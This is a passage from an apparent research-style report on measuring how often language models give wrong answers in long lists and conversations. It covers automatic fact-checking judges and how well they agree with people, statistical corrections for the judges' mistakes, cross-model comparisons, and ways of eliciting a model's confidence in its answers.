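Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. A value of about 0.4 reproduces the 17.1% of questions without errors, if every tail has 13 answers and error rates vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions. The multiplier is 1 + 12 × 0.4 = 5.8, so the 12,400 answers carry about as much information as 2,100 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the 40% figure is therefore about ±2 points instead of ±0.9. For the 200 sampled questions, it would be about ±4.5 points.

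Since real tails differ in length, resampling is more practical than the formula. The researcher draws 953 questions at random from the original 953, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one, and calculates the error rate. She repeats this a thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the error bar. Wen and colleagues say they left out error bars because repeating the manual checks would cost too much, but resampling needs only the existing labels.

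The same arithmetic helps in choosing a sample. A researcher who can make 1,300 checks could check all 13 tail answers for 100 questions, or three random tail answers for each of 433 questions. If ρ is 0.4, the margin of error is about ±6.4 points with the first plan and ±3.6 with the second. It is nearly always better to check a few answers from many questions, except when the researcher wants to study the questions themselves, for example to find out which subjects are hardest.

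### From FActScore to judges that search the web

Automatic judges grew out of efforts to check long texts one claim at a time. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a biography into short statements, such as where the person was born, and measures the share supported by Wikipedia. People did the first checks. The researchers then built an automatic version that looked up passages and used a language model to compare them with each statement.

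SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks facts against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the text into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, sends several search queries and judges whether the results support it. SAFE's labels matched human labels from the FActScore project on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The human annotators had used only Wikipedia, so some of SAFE's advantage probably came from having more sources.

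OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a later judge of the same type. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the factual claims in a reply as self-contained sentences, leaving out repeats. Another run of o3, with a web browser, then checks the claims in groups of ten. It can search up to three times per claim and must label each claim true, false or unsure, with a link and an excerpt as evidence.

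For a list of foods, the splitting step is easy because each entry is already a separate answer. The judge only has to add the question's conditions to each one, so that it checks "raspberries are rich in vitamin A and low in fat" and not some other true statement about raspberries. The limit of three searches matters more, since rare answers are the most likely to need a fourth. In its description of the method, OpenAI does not say whether "unsure" claims count towards the error rate.

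### How closely judges agree with people

OpenAI also used an automatic judge with web access to check answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. To test the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess claims it had extracted, and their assessments matched the judge's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people assessed or how often they agreed with each other.

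The 75% agreement rate is hard to reconcile with the error rates measured by the judge. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the same card, the judge marked 4.5% of claims incorrect for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 12.9% for GPT-4o, the highest of the four models. If it also marked 12.9% of the claims in the human comparison incorrect, people would have had to mark at least another 12.1% to disagree with it on 25% of claims. At that minimum, the people and the judge would never have marked the same claim, which would be strange if both were finding real errors. More likely, the comparison included an unusually large share of claims that the judge had marked incorrect. In that case, the 75% applies to difficult claims and probably understates how often the judge is right on ordinary ones. Either way, a reader can't work out the judge's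 rate of false alarms from the 75%.

Newer system cards add little on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, but describes no comparison with human checkers. For a separate test of fabricated facts, OpenAI warns that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms, and may have affected GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety scores generally shouldn't be compared directly with those in earlier cards, because graders and datasets change. This warning applies equally to factuality scores when the judge has changed.

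*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared labels from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with those of two graduate students on the same 200 claims from the FActScore data. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the students' labels matched each other on 73.0%. The researchers conclude that the model performs on par with an individual annotator. With 200 claims, each percentage has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the model's small lead may be due to chance. The students also disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, so neither student's labels are a good standard. A better test would compare the model's labels with labels the students agreed on after discussion.

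Agreement is much higher when the judge is given the right answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) graded short replies with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then regraded 4,160 of them with GPT-5. The two models agreed on 98.2%, and most disagreements involved replies that one of them had put in an in-between category such as "partially". This shows that the choice of model hardly matters for that task. The grades could still be wrong, since two models can make the same mistake, and we can infer little from this result about tail answers, which have no answer key.

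The wording of an automatic judge's instructions can greatly affect its verdicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano with several prompts, and the number of disagreements with the existing labels varied widely between prompts. A test of one prompt is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same model.

### Judges do worse on long answers

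Fan and colleagues tested whether automatic methods can identify the better of two long answers. They collected 1,618 questions in English and Chinese from exams and a Reddit forum, each with a reference answer that experts had reviewed. Annotators compared 7,323 pairs of replies and chose the more complete and factual one, or declared a tie. The researchers picked pairs of similar quality to make the test hard.

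| Judge | Matches the annotators' choice |
|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Reply length alone | 47.7% |

None of the automatic methods performed nearly as well as the people. Models were particularly bad at recognising ties. The best of them, GPT-4o, identified 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Models also often disagreed with each other. In English, agreement between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was barely above chance (kappa 0.055). Settings also made a large difference. Lowering o1-mini's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its average from 60.9% to 31.0%.

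GPT-5 is the newest judge in these results, and models from late 2026 may do better. Comparing two long texts is also harder than checking whether a lighthouse is on an island, because the judge has to find the important points in both texts and weigh them against each other. Fan and colleagues found that the models they examined most often went wrong by missing key points or by failing to penalise irrelevant or incorrect information. This is a good reason to have the judge check a list one entry at a time instead of asking it which of two 50-item lists is more accurate.

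### Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

An imperfect judge can still give a good estimate of the error rate if researchers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. A false alarm is a correct answer that the judge marks as wrong. A miss is a wrong answer that it passes. If *p* is the true error rate, the share of answers that the judge marks as wrong is:

measured rate = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

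Solving for *p* gives:

p = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge marks 40% of tail answers as wrong, and human fact-checkers find that it misses 10% of wrong answers and marks 15% of correct ones as wrong. The corrected error rate is (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.25 / 0.75, or about 33%. At that rate, about 333 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge marks 300 of them. It also marks 100 of the 667 correct answers, which brings the total to 400, or 40%.

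The corrected error rate is uncertain because the false-alarm and miss rates are estimated from a limited number of human checks. If people checked 200 correct answers and found that the judge had marked 30 of them wrong, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%. The corrected error rate would then lie between about 29% and 38%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the miss rate and for the clustering of answers by question.

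Researchers who check answers from the study itself can use a simpler method. They have people check one random sample of the answers the judge marked as wrong and another of those it passed. In this example, the checkers would find that 75% of the marked answers and about 5.6% of the passed ones are wrong. Weighting by group size gives 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.056, which is again 33%. The checkers should not see the judge's verdicts, for the reasons that apply to Copilot.

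False alarms matter more as models improve. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, the same judge will mark 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.75% of them as wrong, and three quarters of the marked answers will be correct. A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of answers, and a judge misses 10% of each model's errors. If it raises false alarms on 5% of the first model's correct answers and 10% of the second's, their measured error rates will be 13.5% and 18%. The second model's measured rate will be a third higher, although the two are equally accurate. A researcher who compares models with an automatic judge therefore needs human checks on answers from each model.

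## How often the answers are wrong, across models

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that 40.15% of GPT-4's tail answers were unqualified, and that 82.90% of their questions had at least one unqualified tail answer. The second figure is much higher because a question counts even if only one of its 13 or so tail answers is unqualified.

The share of 13-answer tails with at least one wrong answer would be even higher if GPT-4's errors weren't concentrated in certain questions. If errors were spread evenly, an error rate of 12.7%, less than a third of GPT-4's, would produce the same share (1 − 0.873¹³ = 0.829).

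About 4,980 of the 12,400 tail answers (40%) are unqualified. The 790 affected questions average 6.3 unqualified answers each, nearly half of a typical tail. If error rates follow a beta distribution that fits both published figures, the rate is above one half for about 37% of questions. The share of bad entries at the end of a single long list from GPT-4 could therefore easily be close to zero or well over half, depending on the question.

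Wen and colleagues measured these rates only for GPT-4, so their results can't rank models. The same paper reports that 75.12% of LLaMA-2-13B's new answers were correct, an unqualified rate of about 25%, but the difference between that and GPT-4's 40% is no evidence that the smaller model knows more. LLaMA-2-13B's answers come from 200 questions instead of 953, and they aren't the last quarter of a long list. LLaMA-2-13B could also pick up easy answers that GPT-4 missed.

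### A comparison of 34 models

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave the same list questions to 34 models from eight families. Their 44 annotators wrote 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, and a second annotator checked each question and its answer. The researchers later audited 481 of the questions against the source tables and found errors in eight, or 1.7%, mostly because of ambiguous wording.

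Some questions ask for a flat list, such as the films that won a certain award. Others also ask for details about each item, such as the year a stadium opened, its capacity and its home team. The correct lists average 4.67 items. The instructions specify 3 to 10 items, and the scoring doesn't reward declining to answer, which together encourage guessing when a model can correctly name only one item.

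The scoring works in three steps.

1. A program splits the reply into items. It ignores anything the model writes outside the list, even if it is true.
2. The program pairs the model's items with those on the correct list, one to one, so that the paired items share as many words as possible.
3. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each pair matches in meaning. Any of the model's items left without a partner count as wrong.

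People who graded 3,313 items agreed with these verdicts on 92.8% of them.

Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model listed. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can mislead anyone who wants to know how many answers are wrong, because a reply with no wrong items can score lower than one with several. One question asks which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won, and the correct list has four. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba, listed those four and three wrong ones. Its precision is 4/7 and its recall is 4/4, so its F1 is 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. Another question asks which of the singer Dua Lipa's works were nominated for an MTV choreography award, and in which years. The correct list again has four items. The printed reply has only two,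 both correct, so its precision is 2/2, its recall is 2/4 and its F1 is 67.

The table shows F1 for some of the models, which answered from memory. Extended reasoning means the model works through the question at length before answering.

| Model | Extended reasoning | All questions | Flat lists | Lists with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 56.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 |
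| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 36.2 | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 35.0 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 34.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 29.3 | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 27.0 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 16.0 | 22.0 | 7.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | No | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

Every model run without extended reasoning scored below 37. Google's Gemini 3 models scored much higher, but they can't run without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only without it. Eight other models ran both ways and scored 2.7 to 9.2 points higher with extended reasoning. A gain of 9.2 points would close less than half of the 24-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.1 Pro probably recalls more of these facts than GPT-5.4.

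Three models were tested as both base and chat models. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, had an F1 score of 9.1 as a base model, 16.0 as a chat model and 18.7 as a chat model with extended reasoning. The higher chat scores don't necessarily reflect more factual knowledge, because F1 also depends on putting facts in the right kind of list. The base models' prompts also included five worked examples before each question, while the chat models' prompts had none.

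### Wrong items and missing items

The human grading gives actual error rates for three of the models, all without extended reasoning. On an average question, 65.4% of the items GPT-5.4 listed were wrong, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.5% for Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B. GPT-5.4 also missed 62.8% of the correct items, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed 61.7% and Qwen missed 80.9%.

These rates are high partly because half of the graded questions ask for details, and one wrong detail makes the whole item wrong. A model that names the right arena but gets its capacity wrong receives no credit for that item. Based on human grading, the three models averaged an F1 of 40.6 on flat lists and 18.5 on lists with details.

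The order of the top two models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 in this sample, although GPT-5.4 was 1.5 points ahead on the full set. With about 200 questions per model, a difference of four points can easily be due to chance.

The only precision figures for the other models come from a cruder method that checks whether the text of each item appears in the correct answer. This method rejects correct items that are worded differently and counts unrequested details as extra wrong items, so its error rates for flat lists are probably too high. By this measure, 33.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's items on flat lists were wrong, compared with 58.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the requested format almost every time, and its error rate is the lowest among the results without obvious formatting problems.

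Extended reasoning raised precision and recall by similar amounts. For Claude Opus 4.6 on flat lists, precision rose by 4.0 points and recall by 3.4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they rose by 5.8 and 5.5 points. Both models therefore gave a smaller share of wrong items and found more of the correct ones. If extended reasoning had only made them more cautious, recall would have stayed the same or fallen.

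### What makes a list hard

A model that answers poorly from memory may still compile lists well from a source. Gemma 4 31B scored only 16.0 from memory, but 80.5 when Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave it the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. GPT-5.4 mini scored 11 points higher than Gemma from memory, but 75.8 with the page. This suggests that a small model with a search tool could produce better lists than a larger one without it. However, the researchers always supplied the right page, and a real search may return the wrong one or none.

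Errors are concentrated in certain questions here too. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39.2% of the questions. If it listed five items per question, and each item independently had a 43% chance of being right on flat lists and a 22% chance on lists with details, it would score zero on only about 15% of questions.

Every model did better on questions with no time limit than on questions restricted to certain years, such as 2017 to 2024. By subject, all the models did best on travel and worst on lifestyle. Among regions, they did worst on Africa and Asia, but 78% of the questions concern the United States, so there is less evidence about other regions. All the questions are in English, which may make facts from other countries harder to recall than in the local language.

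The number of correct answers a question had made little difference to models' scores. Models typically scored 1 to 3 points higher when the correct list had three items than when it had four or more, and scores stayed about the same from four to eight. Late answers could still be less reliable, because questions with more correct answers may be about better-known subjects.

### Why accuracy falls as answers get longer

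The biography study by Zhao and colleagues varies answer length while keeping the subject the same. For the 183 people, the share of supported claims was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. GPT-4o also described 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and for these the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These are averages over whole texts, so they don't show how accurate the added material is. If every 100 words contain the same number of claims, the error rates of 5.5% at 100 words and 7.8% at 200 mean that about 10% of the claims in the second 100 words were wrong (2 × 7.8 − 5.5 = 10.1). The same calculation gives about 10.6% for the next 300 words, so the error rate nearly doubled after the first 100 words and then levelled off. These estimates are approximate because GPT-4o wrote each biography from scratch instead of extending the shorter one.

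An error rate of 10% is still far below the 40% in GPT-4's tails. One likely reason is that a biography can include safe filler, such as a sentence that praises a judge's commitment to justice. Zhao and colleagues noticed more of this filler in the longer texts. But every entry in a list has to name something, so a model that has run out of foods rich in vitamin A can only stop, repeat itself or name a food that may be wrong.

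For all three pairs of topics they tried, Zhao and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4o ran out of reliable facts. Its answers were 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points more accurate when the words were split between two topics than when they were all about one. For early life and personal life, for example, the share of supported claims rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

The researchers also tested whether one error leads to another. They marked each claim in a biography as right or wrong and measured how well each mark correlated with later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. When they replaced the first sentence with a false one, the second sentence was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% after the original.

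Errors could still be concentrated in certain questions. Zhao and colleagues measured each claim against the average for its own biography, so the correlation didn't rise just because GPT-4o knew little about a person. A list can therefore have many errors because the question is hard for the model, even if no error causes the next. If so, correcting raspberries at number 46 would do little to improve the entries after it. Asking for short lists of fruits, leafy vegetables and herbs would probably help more than asking for one long list of foods, although Zhao and colleagues tested biographies, not lists.

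*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) complicates this explanation. The researchers asked for the same facts in short questions and in longer prompts that combined several requests. Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions. In the longer prompts, accuracy fell steadily from the first fact requested to the last. The prompt set the order, so the models couldn't begin with the facts they knew best.

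Unless the later requests were also harder, that decline suggests that position has an effect of its own, because a shortage of reliable facts doesn't explain it well. Zhao and colleagues found no such effect when they put up to 450 words in front of a section about a person's career. The results may differ because the facts differed in difficulty, since most models in *The Curious Case* got only 30% to 50% of them right, whereas GPT-4o got more than 90% right. Tail answers are closer to the harder facts, so both a shortage of facts and a late position could contribute to their errors.

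Longer answers can also raise a model's score when graders give credit for useful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, where longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers that averaged 4,222 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers that averaged 1,764. OpenAI then deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points for answers shorter than that. The adjustment reversed the ranking, giving GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0 and GPT-5.1 50.9. Neither the original nor the adjusted scores are error rates.

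### Errors in everyday use

People rarely ask a chat model for 78 foods, so error rates in ordinary conversations are probably lower. The table gives the full results from OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic, with each model next to the one OpenAI describes as its successor.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with at least one major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
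| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply about one wrong claim per reply for GPT-4o and o3, and about one in every three replies for gpt-5-thinking. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is too large to come from shorter replies alone, since gpt-5-thinking made only 6% fewer correct claims. Shorter replies may explain more of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o. It made 13% fewer correct claims per reply, so it may have avoided some errors by leaving out less certain facts.

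Error rates were lower on standard test questions than on ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five models, including gpt-5-thinking and o3, on requests for biographies and for descriptions of concepts and objects. Their error rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, all less than half of o3's 12.7% on ChatGPT traffic. A model can find good web pages about famous people and established concepts, but may not find any for a user's question about a local rule or a new product. A low error rate on the standard questions is therefore a poor guide to how often users see errors.

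Later figures from OpenAI look much better, but they show the problem with comparing different system cards. Aigazine, a news site, reports results from the GPT-5.2 card, again on prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The same comparison gives rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking, whereas OpenAI's earlier chart gives 4.5% and 4.8% for what is nominally the same model. The newer figures are therefore lower for claims but higher for responses.

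A change in the model could hardly have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the judge or the way it counts claims. Comparing GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking within the newer card is still reasonable, and shows a modest reduction in errors of about a quarter. Comparing the new 0.8% with the old 4.5% would wrongly suggest a reduction of more than four fifths.

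OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects public claims and their sources. Without a base rate, this figure doesn't show how often either model is wrong. GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate would be 4.75% if GPT-5.3 Instant got 10% of claims wrong, but 0.475% if GPT-5.3 Instant got 1% wrong.

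Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from difficult test questions instead of user prompts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, describes a test in 12 languages built from Wikipedia articles that each existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure about 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it answered (12.1 / 44.8). Both are valid error rates, but the 27% is more relevant to a user who has just received an answer.

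*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined assistants that search the web. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, in 20% of the answers.

The review is better known for finding that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. That figure also includes problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, which the journalists found in 31% of the answers. An answer can be true and still cite the wrong article, so the 20% figure compares better with the other error rates here. News is also an unusually hard test, because the facts change after a model's training ends and the assistant has to find the latest report.

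### Which error rates can be compared

The table brings together the main error rates.

| Source | Model and year | Questions | Unit | Wrong | Checker | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | Long lists, last quarter only | List item | 40.2%, with unverifiable items | Copilot and people | No |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Lists of 3 to 10 items | List item | 65.4% | People, with an answer key | No |
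| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Lists of 3 to 10 items | List item | 61.5% | People, with an answer key | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | Biographies of 100 words | Claim | 5.5% | Automatic | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | Biographies of 500 words | Claim | 9.5% | Automatic | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 2025 | ChatGPT traffic | Claim | 12.9% | Automatic | Yes |
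| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking, 2025 | ChatGPT traffic | Claim | 4.5% | Automatic | Yes |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Four assistants, 2025 | News | Whole answer | 20% | Journalists | Yes |

Only rows from the same source can be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues' two rows show the effect of length on one model, and OpenAI's two rows show a real difference between models on the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are close, and they were tested on too few questions to tell which is better.

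The three GPT-4o rows show how much the questions matter. The model got 5.5% of claims wrong in short biographies without web search and 12.9% wrong on ChatGPT traffic with it. Either the different prompts or the different judges could account for the gap, which surely isn't due to web search.

GPT-4's 40.2% and GPT-5.4's 65.4% both count list items that a model produced from memory, but the tests differed too much to show whether list answers got worse between 2024 and 2026. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked GPT-5.4 about narrow sets, such as the nominees for one award in certain years. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 broad questions that may have hundreds of correct answers, so a plausible guess was much more likely to be right. GPT-5.4, unlike GPT-4, also had to supply correct details for many of its items. However, Wen and colleagues counted only the last quarter of each list, where they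 expected the most errors, which probably raised GPT-4's figure.

Finding out whether newer models make fewer errors in long lists would require asking several models the same semi-open-ended questions and checking their answers in the same way. If errors cluster as they did for GPT-4, checking three random tail answers from each of 433 questions would be enough to distinguish a 30% error rate from a 40% one.

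## Asking the model how sure it is

About 40% of GPT-4's tail answers are unqualified, but a reader who knows this still can't tell which entries on a list to distrust. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, but the confidence they measure depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on questions with one right answer, and it answered 48.0% correctly. Its average confidence was 94.8% when it stated a number along with the answer, 63.6% when they asked for a number afterwards, and 51.3% when they measured how often its repeated answers agreed.

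### The probability of the answer's tokens

This method needs no extra question. The researcher asks for the list as usual and reads the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. This requires an open model or a provider that returns token probabilities.

With the invented figures from earlier, "raspberries" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. Longer names tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for these two tokens is √0.019, or about 0.14.

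Both numbers measure how likely the model was to write "raspberries" next, after 45 other foods. They can be low because the probability is split among many good answers. Correcting for length doesn't fix this, and it favours names with predictable endings. Once a model has written "Cape Hatteras", it is nearly certain to write "Lighthouse" next, whether or not that lighthouse is a correct answer.

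### A stated percentage or grade

A researcher can use any chat interface to send a prompt such as "Name a food that is rich in vitamin A but low in fat, and give the probability that your answer is right, from 0.00 to 1.00." The researcher can also ask for a grade in words, such as "certain", "likely" or "doubtful". These grades then need to be converted to numbers, and the best way is to check what share of the answers with each grade are right.

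The researcher can instead ask for the model's confidence in a second prompt, after the answer. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on single-answer questions from 96.2% to 37.7%, but Qwen2.5 72B's only from 87.9% to 84.9%. A stated confidence of 90% from one prompt therefore can't be compared with 90% from another.

When asked for several answers at once and its confidence in each, Llama 3.1 70B may have treated the confidence figures as shares of 100%, which would make sense only if a single answer could be right. Its highest stated confidence averaged 81.9% on questions with one right answer and 56.9% on questions with six. A prompt for a list should probably state that every answer could be right and that the figures don't have to add up to 100%.

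### P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models answer questions and then judge their own answers. For the vitamin A question, the second prompt would repeat the question, add "Proposed answer: raspberries" and ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next token. If "(A)" gets 0.55, "(B)" gets 0.35 and other tokens get the rest, a researcher can divide 0.55 by the sum of the first two, 0.90, and report 0.61.

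The advantage for lists is that "True" competes only with "False". It doesn't matter how many other foods are rich in vitamin A.

The models in the study were base models, not chat models, and the largest had 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, its P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 examples, the calibration became reasonable, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general.

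Kadavath and colleagues got better judgements on short answers when they also showed the model five of its own attempts. In their example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States after seeing a list of guesses in which Thomas Jefferson appears twice. The list helps because only one man was the third president, so support for Jefferson counts against Monroe. When a question has several right answers, support for one isn't evidence against another. On questions with one to six right answers, showing other candidate answers improved Llama 3.1 70B's judgements but made Qwen2.5 32B's slightly worse.

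If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the researcher can ask the true-or-false question 20 times and use the share of "True" replies. This gives nearly the same average but separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

Separate judgements of this kind may be inconsistent with one another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidences in four options, only one of which could be right, added up to well over 100%, and to even more when the answer was presented as the model's own rather than the user's. Any number of entries in a list can be right, so their confidences have no fixed total to check against, but they should add up to the number of right entries. An average confidence of 0.7 across 52 foods implies that about 36 are right.

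### A verdict after reasoning

For each tail answer, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 a new question, such as whether raspberries are rich in vitamin A but low in fat. They offered a $100 tip for a correct answer, told GPT-4 to think step by step, and included worked examples. They then sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and unverifiable.

The method works through any interface. Reasoning first also lets the model bring up relevant facts, such as the small amount of vitamin A in raspberries, before it gives a verdict.

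The drawback is that a verdict doesn't show how confident the model is. Token probabilities don't help much, because once the model has argued for "correct", that word will usually have a probability near 1, however weak the argument was. A researcher can instead run the prompt ten times and use the fraction of replies that end in "correct" as the confidence, so seven out of ten gives 0.7.

A fact-checker's verdict of "unverifiable" means that the available sources don't settle the matter, but the same verdict from a model without web search can mean little more than that the model can't recall the fact. If a model labels a claim about a well-documented lighthouse "unverifiable", the label may accurately reflect what the model can recall, even though it won't match the fact-check.

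### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and groups replies that mean the same thing. The confidence in an answer is its group's share of the replies. Wang and colleagues took 20 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4o to decide which ones matched. This method needs only the model's text output, but using 20 replies multiplies the cost of generating them by 20.

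Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the same groups but measures how widely the replies spread across all of them:

H = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

P(group) is the group's share of the total probability. If token probabilities are available, the researcher adds up the probabilities of the replies in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise, the researcher can use the fraction of replies that fall in each group. If all replies mean the same thing, H is 0. Wang and colleagues convert H to a confidence with e^(−H), which is 1 when H is 0 and falls as the replies differ more in meaning.

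In the Tylenol example, 18 of 20 replies name the right ingredient. If the other two replies agree with each other, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an H of 0.33 and a confidence of 0.72.

### What goes wrong when many answers are right

For the question about any over-the-counter headache drug, 18 of the 20 replies are again right, but 12 name ibuprofen and 6 name acetaminophen. Ibuprofen gets a confidence of 12/20 = 0.6 and acetaminophen gets 6/20 = 0.3. If the two wrong replies agree, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the confidence from semantic entropy is 0.41, compared with 0.72 when all 18 right replies give the same answer.

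A model that named acetaminophen 6 times and wrong drugs 14 times would also have an agreement score of 0.3 for acetaminophen. The score can't be used to tell the two models apart, although one is right 90% of the time and the other 30%.

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data. Agreement between a model's answers reflects both. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that aleatoric uncertainty in language includes cases where several responses are equally valid. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that a model can know the answer and still produce several valid responses. Someone looking for errors in a list cares only about epistemic uncertainty.

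Token probabilities have the same weakness. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in physics, so a model asked to name one of the winners has to divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick" at the first token. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's first token rose steadily, from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for questions with six.

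### Fifteen methods on 12,000 questions

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions on six subjects: awards, political offices, administrative regions, rivers, languages and types of number. Each subject has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

Every question asks the model to name one thing, such as a person who received an award between two years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the wording. Except for the number questions, the facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and the researchers kept only well-known subjects whose records looked complete. Ten experts then removed another 19% of the subjects. The experts agreed very closely (kappa 0.94), which is unusual for factual labels, probably because the questions are clear-cut.

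The researchers tested 15 variants of the methods described here on nine 2024 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Confidence, one right answer | Confidence, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
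|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 94.8 | 92.3 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
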